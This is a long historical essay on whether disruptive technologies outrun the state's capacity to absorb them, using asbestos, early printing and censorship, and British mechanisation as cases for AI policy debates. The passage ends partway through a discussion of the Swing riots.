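# Do disruptive technologies outrun the state's ability to absorb them? The historical record and what it means for AI

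## The claim and how history could test it

People who say that disruptive technologies outrun the state mean that a powerful new technology usually unsettles work, politics or public safety before the government has the rules, staff and money to deal with it. The sociologist William Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag" in 1922, and legal scholars now call it the "pacing problem". In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use this claim to argue for slowing the technology or preparing governments sooner. A technology is disruptive in this sense if it lets many people or firms do something that existing jobs, laws and authorities do not provide for.

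The claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that harm usually arrives before an effective response. The strong form adds that the delay is long and damaging, and that slowing the technology would have avoided it. The weak form could be true of nearly every invention without justifying slowing any of them, since the benefits may outweigh modest harm during a short delay. Only the strong form bears directly on policy. It is also much harder to establish, because it depends on a comparison with a slower history that nobody observed, and on the assumption that a government with more time would have used it.

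### Absorbing a technology

A society absorbs a technology when it keeps the harms within bounds that its members accept, without giving up most of the benefits. Law is only one way to do this. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond imagines that everyone suddenly owns cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could give up their old expectations of privacy, they could line their homes and underwear with lead, or the state could ban the glasses and send inspectors to look for them. Hammond doubts that people would agree not to use the glasses, since each person gains by using them whatever the others do. When the harm is lost wages, relief payments are another option.

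The accepted bounds change over time. A factory that seemed tolerable in 1900 may look scandalous a century later, so to test the claim fairly, historians need to apply the standards of the period, or at least say when they are applying later ones.

### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to do what it decides to do, such as collect taxes, gather information, staff agencies, enforce rules and pay for relief. *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (Besley and Persson 2009) concentrates on two parts of it. Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise revenue, which depends, for example, on competent tax auditors. Legal capacity consists of courts, trained judges and property registers. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) adds administrative capacity, meaning the skilled officials, records and monitoring that regulation needs, and coercive capacity, the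 force that keeps order and compels compliance.

State capacity is close to what the sociologist Michael Mann calls infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions across the whole territory. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann 1984) distinguishes it from despotic power, the freedom to act without routine negotiation with other groups. A ruler who can decree anything may still have very little infrastructural power. Mann gives the example of the Roman and Chinese emperors, who could have almost any subject within reach killed on a whim. Yet no state before about 1850 could assess and tax its people's incomes at source. Modern democracies have little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power.

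Capacity also takes time to build, and Besley and Persson put this into a small model with two periods. In each period the government chooses a tax rate t and a level of legal support for markets p, but it cannot go beyond the capacities it has inherited:

t ≤ τ and p ≤ π,

where τ is fiscal and π legal capacity. In the first period it can pay to raise both for the second, at costs F(τ₂ − τ₁) and L(π₂ − π₁). A government that discovers a new need today therefore has to meet it with the auditors and judges its predecessors paid for. Both cost functions are convex, which means that each further unit of capacity costs more than the one before. It follows that a large increase in one hurried step costs more than the same increase in stages. Besley and Persson did not have new technologies in mind, and their model leaves out how fast a need can grow. It does explain how a willing government can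 still be late.

Testing the claim requires a measure of state capacity that does not depend on the outcome. Brambor and colleagues, in *The Lay of the Land*, point out that scholars often infer capacity from results such as vaccination rates or violent crime. If a historian infers weak capacity from the damage a technology did, weak capacity will always seem to explain that damage. Hanson and Sigman's index partly avoids this problem but starts only in 1960. For earlier periods the evidence is cruder: how many inspectors a government appointed, what taxes it collected, and how often it prosecuted.

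### Three delays

A government's response can be delayed at three stages. Recognition delay runs from the first large harm until the authorities know of it and accept its cause. Legislative delay runs from that acceptance until a binding rule applies. Enforcement delay runs from then until officials regularly find and punish breaches. *Fiscal Monetary Activism*, a Brookings Institution paper, quotes a passage in which the economist Milton Friedman divides the lags of economic policy in much the same way. His last lag, between an action and its effects, is broader than enforcement delay, since firms can obey a rule that does not work.

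Britain's response to asbestos had all three delays. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with the factory inspector Lucy Deane, who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry that a patient had claimed nine workmates from the same room had died, all at around thirty. Nobody checked, and the inquiry left asbestos out of its findings on industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British Factory Inspectorate began a full study in 1928 and published it in 1930. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of 363 workers and in 66% of those with twenty years or more in the trade. The government issued regulations in 1931, and there were two prosecutions between then and 1968.

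On these dates, recognition took 32 years, legislation about two, and enforcement more than 35. Lawmaking, the stage most people picture when they hear that law lags behind technology, was the shortest part of the delay. Asbestos use went on much longer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that Britain decided to ban white asbestos only in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report.

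The historian Peter Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, argues that the long delay in recognising the danger is an illusion of hindsight. The early warnings were brief, with asbestos taking up fewer than six lines of the inspectors' 536-page annual report for 1899. The industry employed under 4,000 people in 1921, doctors easily mistook the disease for tuberculosis, and standard works on occupational illness left it out. The state had rules in force within four years of the first inquiry in March 1928, and Bartrip finds no complaint of delay from anyone involved at the time. This is a good defence of the officials of 1898, but a weaker one for the years after 1906, when checking the deaths among workers from a single workroom would have tested the doctor's story.

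How well the rules were enforced is also disputed. Bartrip finds that the inspectors were satisfied with the industry's compliance, so the lack of prosecutions might mean that few firms broke the rules. Recorded deaths doubled between 1931 and 1957 while asbestos imports grew by more than 600%, and Bartrip infers that the industry had become safer for its size. That comparison makes the rules look more effective than they were, because the disease usually develops only after ten or more years of exposure, and many of the deaths in 1957 resulted from exposure when the industry was smaller. Gee and Greenberg also report that a parliamentary ombudsman strongly criticised the inspectors over one Yorkshire factory in the 1970s. The regulations covered only parts of manufacturing and did not protect insulation workers, who faced greater danger than factory workers.

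Each delay has its own remedy. Health records and monitoring help people recognize harm sooner, standing powers to make rules speed up legislation, and enforcement needs inspectors. Slowing the technology means fewer people suffer while the evidence builds up, but it does little to speed up the evidence. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, appears on average about forty years after first exposure, and doctors would have learned nothing about it from a pause before anyone had breathed the dust.

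### Unable or unwilling

Some governments that seem slow to act have the means but choose not to use them, and remedies for incapacity do not help in those cases. In *Forbearance*, the political scientist Alisha Holland (2016) uses the title term for the intentional and revocable non-enforcement of law, and argues that politicians often withhold sanctions to win votes or collect rents. With the English labour law of 1351, by contrast, the state wanted to act but lacked the means. After the Black Death had killed between 30% and 50% of the population, the ruling class tried to freeze wages and imprison workers who changed jobs. According to an essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, enforcement failed and wages rose.

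A state that cannot enforce a law can look the same from outside as one that chooses not to, since in both cases the law is on the books and nobody is punished. For this reason, Hanson and Sigman warn against judging a state's capacity by its effects on society. Comparisons provide better evidence. If enforcement picks up soon after an election while budgets and staff stay the same, the state was already able to enforce the law. The same is true if it polices one trade closely and ignores a similar one whose owners have more influence.

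Legislatures, like inspectors, can choose not to act, and they have a standing motive to do so. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign, whereas the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. A parliament may also judge that a technology's benefits outweigh its harms, and it may be right. Even if it is wrong, the technology has not outrun the state in such a case, because the state chose not to act.

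### What would count against the claim

The clearest counterexample would be a technology that had effective rules in force before it did large harm. Investigators have to define "large" in advance, or any early accident could be taken as proof that the rules came too late.

A technology might also do real harm that existing institutions can contain without new laws. Courts can award damages under old principles, insurers can refuse risky business, and relief systems can support people who lose their work. The R Street Institute essay makes a version of this argument for AI, suggesting that limited regulation, strong universities, markets and the rule of law may be enough if AI resembles the changes of recent generations. The essay leaves open the possibility of a much deeper transformation, for which those tools would be inadequate.

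Finally, the response to a danger may do most of the damage. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, write that the American campaign against swine flu in 1976 led to some deaths, though the danger proved unreal. The Foundation for American Innovation essay calls the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 excessive, and estimates that there were 1,600 additional road deaths over the following year as people avoided flying. Those deaths reflect public fear more than the effect of any rule, which shows how hard it can be to attribute a harm to the right cause.

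### Selection, timing and cause

People remember the technologies that caused trouble, so a sample of remembered cases will show trouble nearly everywhere, which is a selection bias. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* contained only cases in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but, according to Hansen and Tickner, received no suitable ones.

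Hansen and Tickner then collected 88 alleged false alarms and accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later science gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight in the United States. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the underlying study used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as real. Even if every classification were correct, four out of 88 would not be the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the 88 are complaints that critics of regulation chose to make. Calculating that rate would require a list of all precautionary rules, including the many that nobody has complained about.

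A dispute over whether Europe or the United States regulates risk more cautiously shows how much the choice of cases matters. The political scientist David Vogel examined a number of prominent cases and concluded that Europe had overtaken the United States around 1990. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, his opponents Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) rely on a sample of 100 risks between 1970 and 2004, which Fabry and Garbasso (2014) describe as a random draw from a list of 2,878. Europe and the United States were equally cautious throughout in about a third of the sample, and traded places in the way Vogel had described in only 5%. Famous cases can show how a delay comes about, but not how common delays are. A proper test of the claim about technology and the state would therefore start as the 2013 study did, from a list of a period's inventions compiled without regard to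 the trouble they caused.

A test of the claim can also go wrong by looking only at laws passed in response to a harm. Such laws always come after the harm, so their dates can't show whether the state is generally slow to respond. It is better to start with the technology, date its first use, the first credible warning and the first large harm, and then look for every rule that applied, including general ones already in force. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* took a similar approach, asking its contributors when the first credible scientific warning came and what the responsible bodies then did or failed to do.

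Even a correct sequence of dates does not establish cause. Besley and Persson observe that countries with high income taxes also tend to have more private credit and higher incomes, but caution that shared history and institutions may explain all three. The same problem applies to technology and unrest. If towns with a new machine have more riots, the machine may have caused them, or fast-growing towns may be quicker both to buy machines and to riot.

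Economists often deal with this by means of an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. To take an invented example, suppose the machine runs on water power and is cheaper to operate beside a steep river. Among towns on steep rivers 50% install it, against 30% elsewhere, and riots break out in 16% of the steep-river towns, against 12% elsewhere. The river has raised adoption by 20 percentage points and riots by 4. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of the machine:

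4 / 20 = 0.2,

or one additional riot for every five towns that took up the machine because of their river. The number applies to those towns only, and may be quite wrong for towns that would have bought the machine anyway.

The method works only if the river makes a real difference to adoption of the machine and affects the riots in no other way. The data can confirm the first condition, but no calculation can fully establish the second. If steep rivers run through hill country with poor farms and hungry labourers, the estimate would include the effect of hunger on the riots as part of the machine's effect. Judging such a study therefore depends mostly on knowing the place and period well enough to think of other ways the river could be linked to the riots.

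## Printing in Europe, 1450 to 1710

Johann Gutenberg built the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and his Bible was on sale by 1455. The economist Jared Rubin reports in *Printing and Protestants* (2012) that 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press by 1500. Printers had by then produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. Book prices fell by about 85%, helped by better paper-making and oil-based ink.

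The Church was one of the first large customers for printing. It ordered indulgences, service books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Some bishops cared more about identical copies than about price. Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* describes how Bishop Rudolf of Scherenberg brought in three printers to produce a corrected prayer book for his clergy, which appeared in 1479. People took some time to trust the press. In Regensburg, proofreaders checked every copy of a mass book printed in 1485. They found the copies identical and thanked God for a miracle.

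### Rules before the Reformation

Church and state began to regulate printing early. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV authorised the rector of the University of Cologne to penalise anyone who printed or sold heretical books (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, *Freedom of the Press?*, 2021). On 22 March 1485 the Archbishop of Mainz, Berthold of Henneberg, banned translations into German unless qualified censors had approved them, on pain of excommunication, fines and confiscation. He argued in the edict that German was too poor a language to express the highest ideas of religion and that unlearned readers could not pick out the true meaning of scripture (quoted in Kawohl). Popes issued further orders in 1487 and 1501, and in 1502 Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain began to require a permit to print or import books.

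These rulers feared heresy, and they legislated against it decades before the danger arrived in 1517, when Martin Luther published his attack on indulgences. By that standard, printing is a poor example of slow lawmaking.

In Michael Mann's terms, Berthold lacked the infrastructural power to enforce his edict. His spiritual authority reached from Hildesheim in the north to Chur in the Alps, but he governed only the districts around Mainz and Aschaffenburg and depended on other rulers elsewhere. Rudolf of Scherenberg helped by having the edict printed and read from the pulpits of Würzburg. Augsburg also lay within Berthold's province, and a generation later its printers led the production of Reformation pamphlets. Becker and colleagues find that states, universities, guilds and papal envoys across Europe all tried to control printing at this time, under unclear laws and with uncertain results.

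### Luther and the printers

Luther's Ninety-five Theses, dated 31 October 1517, had been printed in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel by the end of the year. Papal theologians in Rome were examining them by January 1518 (Zhao 2023, *Rethinking “Distance From”*). Pope Leo X condemned Luther's errors in 1520, and in 1521 Emperor Charles V banned anyone from owning or reading Luther's works. The ban came less than four years after the theses and was binding law throughout the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of territories that covered most of Central Europe.

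The law had little effect on the presses. Zhao finds that printers in 63 cities published Luther's works between 1517 and 1530, and historians estimate that some ten million copies of Reformation pamphlets came out in roughly the same years. When printers inside and outside a 400-kilometre circle around Wittenberg, Luther's home, issued the same title, those outside were on average only about a month behind. An official trying to stop a pamphlet at its source would usually have found that printers elsewhere were already producing it.

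The emperor could not enforce the ban without the city councils, and many of them chose not to help him. Of the 65 imperial cities, which answered directly to the emperor, 50 accepted the Reformation permanently or for a time. Several councils brought in reforming preachers themselves, and some councillors hoped to acquire Church property.

It is harder to establish whether the press caused the Reformation to succeed. Rich, literate and self-governing towns had reasons to adopt both printing and Protestantism, so the two could have gone together even if neither affected the other. Rubin tries to address this by using each city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, and Rubin assumes that distance from it did not otherwise affect a city's religion. Rubin estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to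 be Protestant by 1530. The estimate falls to 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 by 1600, which Rubin attributes to politics and the later spread of presses to other cities.

Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz is a valid instrument for the spread of printing. By 1480 more than 120 cities, in what are now 12 countries, had presses, so being far from Mainz can hardly have prevented a city from getting one by 1500. Zhao suggests that distance predicts printing and Protestantism mainly because neighbouring places resemble one another. Zhao tested a similar instrument by taking an earlier regression that explained the adoption of Protestantism by distance from Wittenberg, and replacing Wittenberg with each of 25 other places. Distance from 24 of them also gave a statistically significant result. The 24 included Rome and Catholic Vienna, and being nearer to either appeared to make a city more Protestant.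 Zhao then simulated a belief that spread from one randomly chosen point and measured distance from a different one. Distance from the wrong point was statistically significant in 94% of trials.

These tests, most of which concern Wittenberg, show that a distance instrument would be expected to produce a strong statistical result whether or not the explanation behind it is true. They do not show that Rubin's estimates are wrong. Distance from Mainz may also partly measure the strength of Catholic enforcement, because Spain is far from Mainz and the Spanish Inquisition had been prosecuting heretics since 1478. Rubin's figures are best read as evidence of a close association, and the size of the effect is still uncertain.

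Older heresies, though a rougher comparison, show that large revolts did not depend on printing. The followers of Jan Hus in Bohemia fought wars in the 1420s, before Europe had a press. In 1476 a shepherd named Hans Böhm announced near Würzburg that God would abolish taxes and class distinctions. He is said to have drawn crowds of up to 40,000 by preaching alone, and 30,000 followers reportedly besieged the fortress after his arrest. Rudolf of Scherenberg's government burned him, and the movement ended. Printing probably made a revolt much harder to confine to one region, because killing or silencing the preacher no longer stopped the message.

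### Witch trials

Printing also spread ideas that the authorities were glad to act on. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor whose campaigns had met resistance from churchmen, published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook for hunting witches. People had believed in witchcraft for centuries, but Kramer's book presented witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and told secular judges how to investigate them with torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which courts ordinarily did not allow. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions by 1650. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

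Records from 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire allow a test of the connection between the *Malleus* and witch trials. About a quarter of these places held at least one trial. The odds that a city would hold its first trial in a given year were about 30% higher when roughly three editions of the *Malleus* had come out in the previous ten years than when only one had. Trials in nearby towns also raised the odds, as did close trading links with other well-connected cities. Bad weather, which some historians think led people to look for scapegoats, made no measurable difference.

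The 30% is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the estimate compares periods with many editions to periods with few, and anything else that changed over those decades could explain the difference. If the *Malleus* caused the trials, one might expect cities near its printers to have started them sooner, but distance from the place of printing had no detectable effect. Books travel, so this does not rule out an influence. Printers may also have only been responding to an existing demand for persecution, although just five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489.

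The results for state capacity are mixed. Free and imperial cities, which governed themselves, had nearly six times the odds of starting trials. Members of the Hanseatic League, a group of northern trading cities that were often just as independent in practice, had odds 82% lower. Seats of bishops did not differ from other cities. Self-government is only a rough measure of capacity, however, because a city that controlled its own court did not necessarily have skilled judges or much money. The Hanseatic cities were also further from the places that printed the *Malleus* and from the fighting between Catholics and Protestants.

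The economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama argue that fragmented legal authority let persecution spread and that strong central government suppressed it. The result for free cities fits this argument, since no higher authority could effectively overrule a city court that adopted Kramer's methods, but the Hanseatic result fits less easily. If Johnson and Koyama are right, the remedy was courts of appeal and rules of evidence, and a slower spread of printing would have been a very indirect substitute. The killing in this case was done by public officials who had absorbed the new technology quickly and used it badly.

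### The Index and its costs

The Catholic authorities moved from banning individual works to publishing lists of banned books. The University of Paris issued the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, 27 years after Luther's theses, and Louvain, Venice, Portugal and Spain followed within a few years. Pope Paul IV's Roman Index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were listed only because of who wrote them. Printers, booksellers and scholars objected, and a revised version appeared in 1564. France and most of Germany did not accept it, and the Spanish Inquisition kept its own list.

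Becker and colleagues tested whether the indexes worked by comparing forbidden and permitted authors before and after each one, city by city and decade by decade. Before the Paris index, an author it later banned had a 2.3% chance of being in print in a given city within 500 kilometres in a given decade. The index reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds. Most indexes had more effect inside the issuing state than outside it. The Louvain index, for instance, cut the chance by 2.5 points inside its jurisdiction and 1.0 outside, and the Munich index of 1582 cut it by 1.2 points inside and 0.2 outside.

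These effects are large for a sixteenth-century government, and they occurred where a ruler, a court or an inquisition backed the list. The Roman Index was less effective. Becker and colleagues found a borderline effect on whether authors appeared in print and no detectable effect on the number of works. The Index made no difference to the printing of Protestant reformers, but printers near Rome had rarely published them even before 1559. In the Protestant cities of the Empire, authors whom the Church had banned or would later ban accounted for around 60% of editions from about 1517 to 1550. The lists could keep a Catholic region Catholic, but they came too late to win back a region whose rulers had become Protestant.

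Spain is close to the counterexample described earlier, a state with effective rules in place before the harm. Its permit law was 15 years older than Luther's theses, and the Inquisition was older still. The first Spanish index, in 1551, had almost no measurable effect, and Becker and colleagues think this is because the Inquisition was already punishing authors and printers. Spanish presses rarely printed the ten leading Protestant authors. The Inquisition may not be the only reason, since paper was expensive in Spain and the printing industry was small, and nobody knows how many Spaniards would have bought Luther's books if they could.

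Successful censorship also did harm. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) follows scholars at Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750 and counts their publications in modern library catalogues. Between 1470 and 1539, the median published scholar had 93 publications in Italy and 77 in Britain and Ireland. By 1680 to 1749, the median had fallen to 27 in Italy and risen to 137 in Britain and Ireland.

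To estimate how much of this decline was due to censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the one before. Books are either compliant with Church doctrine or revolutionary, and without censorship the average usefulness of revolutionary books, k, grows as follows:

k (next generation) = (1 + ν) × k × m × μ

Here m is the share of printers who produce revolutionary books, μ is the number of books a person can buy in a lifetime, and ν is the contribution of new ideas. Censorship removes some revolutionary books before the next generation can read them, so k grows more slowly. Printers choose whichever kind of book is better, so m also falls, and the loss builds up with each generation. In the model, a Church that censors 18% of revolutionary books reduces the revolutionary share of authors from 52% to 29% over two centuries, whereas without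 censorship the share would have reached 62%.

Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that average log publications per Italian scholar would have been 43% higher by 1680 to 1749 if the Church had not censored books, with a range of 27% to 59% under other assumptions. If Italian incomes had not fallen, the gain would have been only 12%. The 43% applies to the logarithm, so the effect on the number of publications is far larger. When they apply it to the actual data, the average log rises from 3.4 to 4.88, or from about 30 publications to about 130.

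That is a large effect for a policy that condemned works by between 5% and 11% of published scholars in any period. It is so large because of the compounding, which the model assumes and the data cannot directly confirm. The model does reproduce the British rise fairly well with censorship set to zero, and there are individual examples of the mechanism. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for canon law, though perhaps for personal reasons. The Index seems likely to have seriously damaged Italian learning, but the precise figure deserves little weight.

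### The Ottoman Empire

Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Armenian and Greek presses followed, although historians have often used the Ottoman Empire as the example of a state that kept the press out altogether. Any restriction therefore applied mainly to printing in the Arabic script. In the traditional account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, but no text of either decree is known, and some historians doubt that there was a general ban. In 1727, nearly 280 years after Gutenberg, Sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to print books in Turkish, provided that they were not about religion.

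If there was a ban, it was far broader than the Roman Index, which left printers free to publish approved authors. The long absence of Turkish printing could also reflect weak demand, readers' preference for manuscripts, or opposition from scribes and religious scholars. The Ottoman case can't show that a late press prevented a religious revolt like Luther's, because Ottoman Islam had no equivalent of the papacy for a reformer to break from. It does show that a society could go largely without a useful technology for centuries, though historians still can't say how much of this was government policy.

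### English licensing and its collapse

English governments left much of their enforcement to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, which searched for illegal books in return for a monopoly of the trade. Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, supported this system, and its decree of 1637 set out the strictest controls so far. This was a cheap way to police the trade, but it depended on a partnership between the Crown and the guild that a political crisis could break.

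Control of the English press broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber. Parliament began trying to restore control almost at once. The First Amendment Encyclopedia lists orders of July 1641 and January 1642 that required the Stationers to record who brought them material to print, and another of March 1643 to seize "scandalous and lying Pamphlets". A licensing ordinance then passed the Commons on 10 June 1643 and the Lords on 14 June (David Como, *Print, Censorship, and Ideological Escalation in the English Civil War*, 2012). Critics, including the poet John Milton, thought it hardly different from the royal decree of 1637.

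Publishing had meanwhile grown rapidly. Cyndia Clegg's *The end of censorship* (2009) cites counts of 2,177 titles for 1641, more than in any earlier year, and 4,188 for 1642, a total that no year matched again until the eighteenth century. Most historians credit the end of royal censorship, but D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert have disputed this. Political news was also in great demand in those years, which gave printers a reason to publish more. Title counts may exaggerate the growth if printers were switching from long books to short pamphlets.

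The new ordinance of June 1643 followed two years of weak orders, but it worked only in part because of problems with enforcement. Como describes a raid in February 1644 on Gregory Dexter, who had printed unlicensed works by Milton and the religious dissenter Roger Williams. Afterwards Dexter's name disappeared from title pages, and he sold his press. The writer Clement Walker complained that he had "found the Presse obstructed", but he published without a licence anyway.

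### Did printing cause the Civil War?

War between Charles I and Parliament broke out in August 1642, a year after the controls on printing collapsed. England had had printing since 1476, so the press alone cannot explain why war came in 1642. The sudden surge in uncensored print is a more plausible cause. Because the war followed the collapse so closely, it has become appealing as a warning about new technology, and Samuel Hammond draws on it in his argument about AI.

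Much of the crisis was under way before the surge in printing. Charles had ruled without Parliament from 1629 and raised taxes on his own authority. His attempt to impose the Anglican Prayer Book on the Scots led to a revolt, and an Irish rebellion followed in October 1641. Revisionist historians, as summarised in The New York Review of Books, hold that king and Parliament would have settled their dispute peacefully if the Irish rebellion had not made raising an army urgent. According to the publisher Gale, the first newsbook of domestic news came out in November 1641, a month after the rebellion began. The end of press control was itself a result of the crisis, because Parliament had abolished Star Chamber during its quarrel with the king.

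The press may still have made matters worse. The historian Tim Harris points out that it was not until the second half of 1641, just when publishing took off, that the country divided into the two sides that would fight the war. *Print and Public Politics in Seventeenth-Century England* (2007) reports that critics of the revisionists find a far less harmonious country in printed texts than the revisionists describe. Print also mattered once the fighting had started. *The impact of the press in the English Civil War* (2022) quotes the historian Ann Hughes as saying that Como's research shows that a lively press was central to the radical wing of Parliament's cause, and that radical militancy was crucial to Parliament's victory.

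The press may have spread alarm and hardened opinion during a crisis with other origins, or it may mostly have reported divisions that already existed. The dates fit both accounts equally well. To tell them apart, historians would need to know whether districts that received more pamphlets in 1641 took sides earlier or more firmly than similar districts that received few. Without that comparison, the claim that printing caused the war goes well beyond the evidence. The Cromwell Association observes that no single explanation of the war has broad support, and people at the time were no surer. Bulstrode Whitelocke, who sat in the Parliament that fought the king, blamed "one unexpected accident after another".

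### The end of licensing, 1695 to 1710

After the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament strengthened the licensing system. Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive of historical documents, lists the Licensing Act as in force from 1662 to 1679 and from 1685 to 1695. The Act required approval before publication and protected the Stationers' commercial privileges.

The Act ended because the House of Commons let it expire. Members had renewed it in the sessions of 1692–93 and 1693–94, hearing more complaints about it each time. A reference article from EBSCO calls the final lapse "deliberate inaction". The philosopher John Locke went through the Act clause by clause in a 1694 memorandum, concentrating on its practical restraints on publishing rather than on an abstract right to a free press. Most modern scholars, following the Victorian historian Macaulay, have treated the press freedom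 that followed as an accident. *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered* disagrees, citing the debates over free speech at the time. Even if that freedom was an accident, Parliament could have renewed the law, as it had twice in the previous three years.

The lapse brought a wave of pirated and seditious printing, according to *When the Law Advances Access to Learning* (2017), an article on Locke and copyright. The Stationers lobbied for renewed protection, but booksellers had no statute to protect their copies for 15 years, until Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, the first modern copyright law, in 1710. It gave authors the right to their new books for 14 years, renewable once if they were still alive, and gave the owners of existing books 21 years.

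The statute could be enforced without licensers or guild searches. Anyone who printed a protected book without permission forfeited the copies and owed a penny for every sheet, half of it to the Crown and half to whoever brought the case. Parliament left seditious writing to the ordinary courts, which could punish an author or printer only after publication.

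## Mechanised work in Britain, 1760 to 1878

In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning frame and James Watt an improved steam engine. Over the next century machines took over most of the spinning, weaving and threshing in Britain. The printing press had mainly troubled rulers and churches, but these machines changed ordinary people's pay and working hours. Parliament could punish people who broke the machines, regulate the mills, or support people who lost their jobs. Parliament was far quicker to punish than to regulate, and the system of support already existed before the machines.

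### Did wages stand still?

Friedrich Engels, who described the English working class in the 1840s, believed that industrialists had grown rich while their workers gained nothing. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) argues that this was largely true of the decades before Engels wrote. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose 46%, but real wages, meaning what a worker's pay could buy, rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

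Allen explains the pause with a model of growth in which only property owners save. New technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose, and the owners invested them in more mills and machines. Wages began to keep pace with output once the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology needed. If the model is right, a heavy tax on profits to compensate workers would also have slowed the investment that later raised their pay.

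Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures. He calculates that Allen's own method gives a rise in output per worker of 39%, and more recent estimates of national income give 38%. The 12% rise in wages is also uncertain. It comes from an index by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own cost-of-living index would make it 18%. Two rival wage series show rises of 46.5% and 35%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them and keeps the money wages that Allen used, because his main objection is to the prices.

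The share of national income that goes to labour is the wage bill divided by the value of everything the country produces:

labour's share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

Here w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y the quantity of output and p its price, so the wage has to be divided by the price of output. Allen did not have a good index of output prices and used the cost of living instead. The two price measures diverged because British output included a great deal of cotton cloth, much of it for export, and cloth became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. Measured against output prices, wages rose by about 44% between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker.

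Allen and Crafts both estimate labour's share at 55.8% in 1800. By 1840 it had fallen to 49.0% in Allen's estimates but risen to 59.2% in Crafts's. The share going to profits rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but Crafts finds that this came mostly at the expense of landowners' rents, whose share fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

Anticipating an objection about prices, Allen also calculated the shares in the money of the day, which needs no price index, and found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. That calculation relies on older national accounts, whose growth rates Crafts considers much too high. Independent estimates put labour's share at about 57% in 1846, a figure from Allen's own later work, and 58% in 1856. Crafts therefore has the better case on the division of income.

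The cost of living is still the right index for judging whether a family could buy more than its grandparents could, and Crafts also finds very little improvement by that measure, with real earnings rising by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820. He blames rapid population growth and slow progress in productivity. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4% of workers. Technology changed Britain slowly before 1830, and living standards barely moved for several reasons. Economists who cite the pause as a warning about AI usually have in mind a fast technology that moved income from workers to owners.

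Some trades also fared differently from the average. Mechanical spinning at first made handloom weavers prosperous by giving them plenty of yarn. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Power looms then took over their work, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Labour's share of national income could still hold steady because other workers were gaining.

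### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers lost winter earnings to the threshing machine. Threshing by hand, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and adoption sped up only after 1810. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Farmers could run the machines with women and boys.

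In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Threatening letters went out in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The machines were not necessarily the cause of the unrest, since the harvest had been poor and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium.

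*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares records of the machines with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The machine records come from official farming surveys and from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers between 1800 and July 1830. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one. After adjusting for population density, occupations, distance from the first riot and other differences, the paper found that each machine was associated with about 0.39 additional riots.

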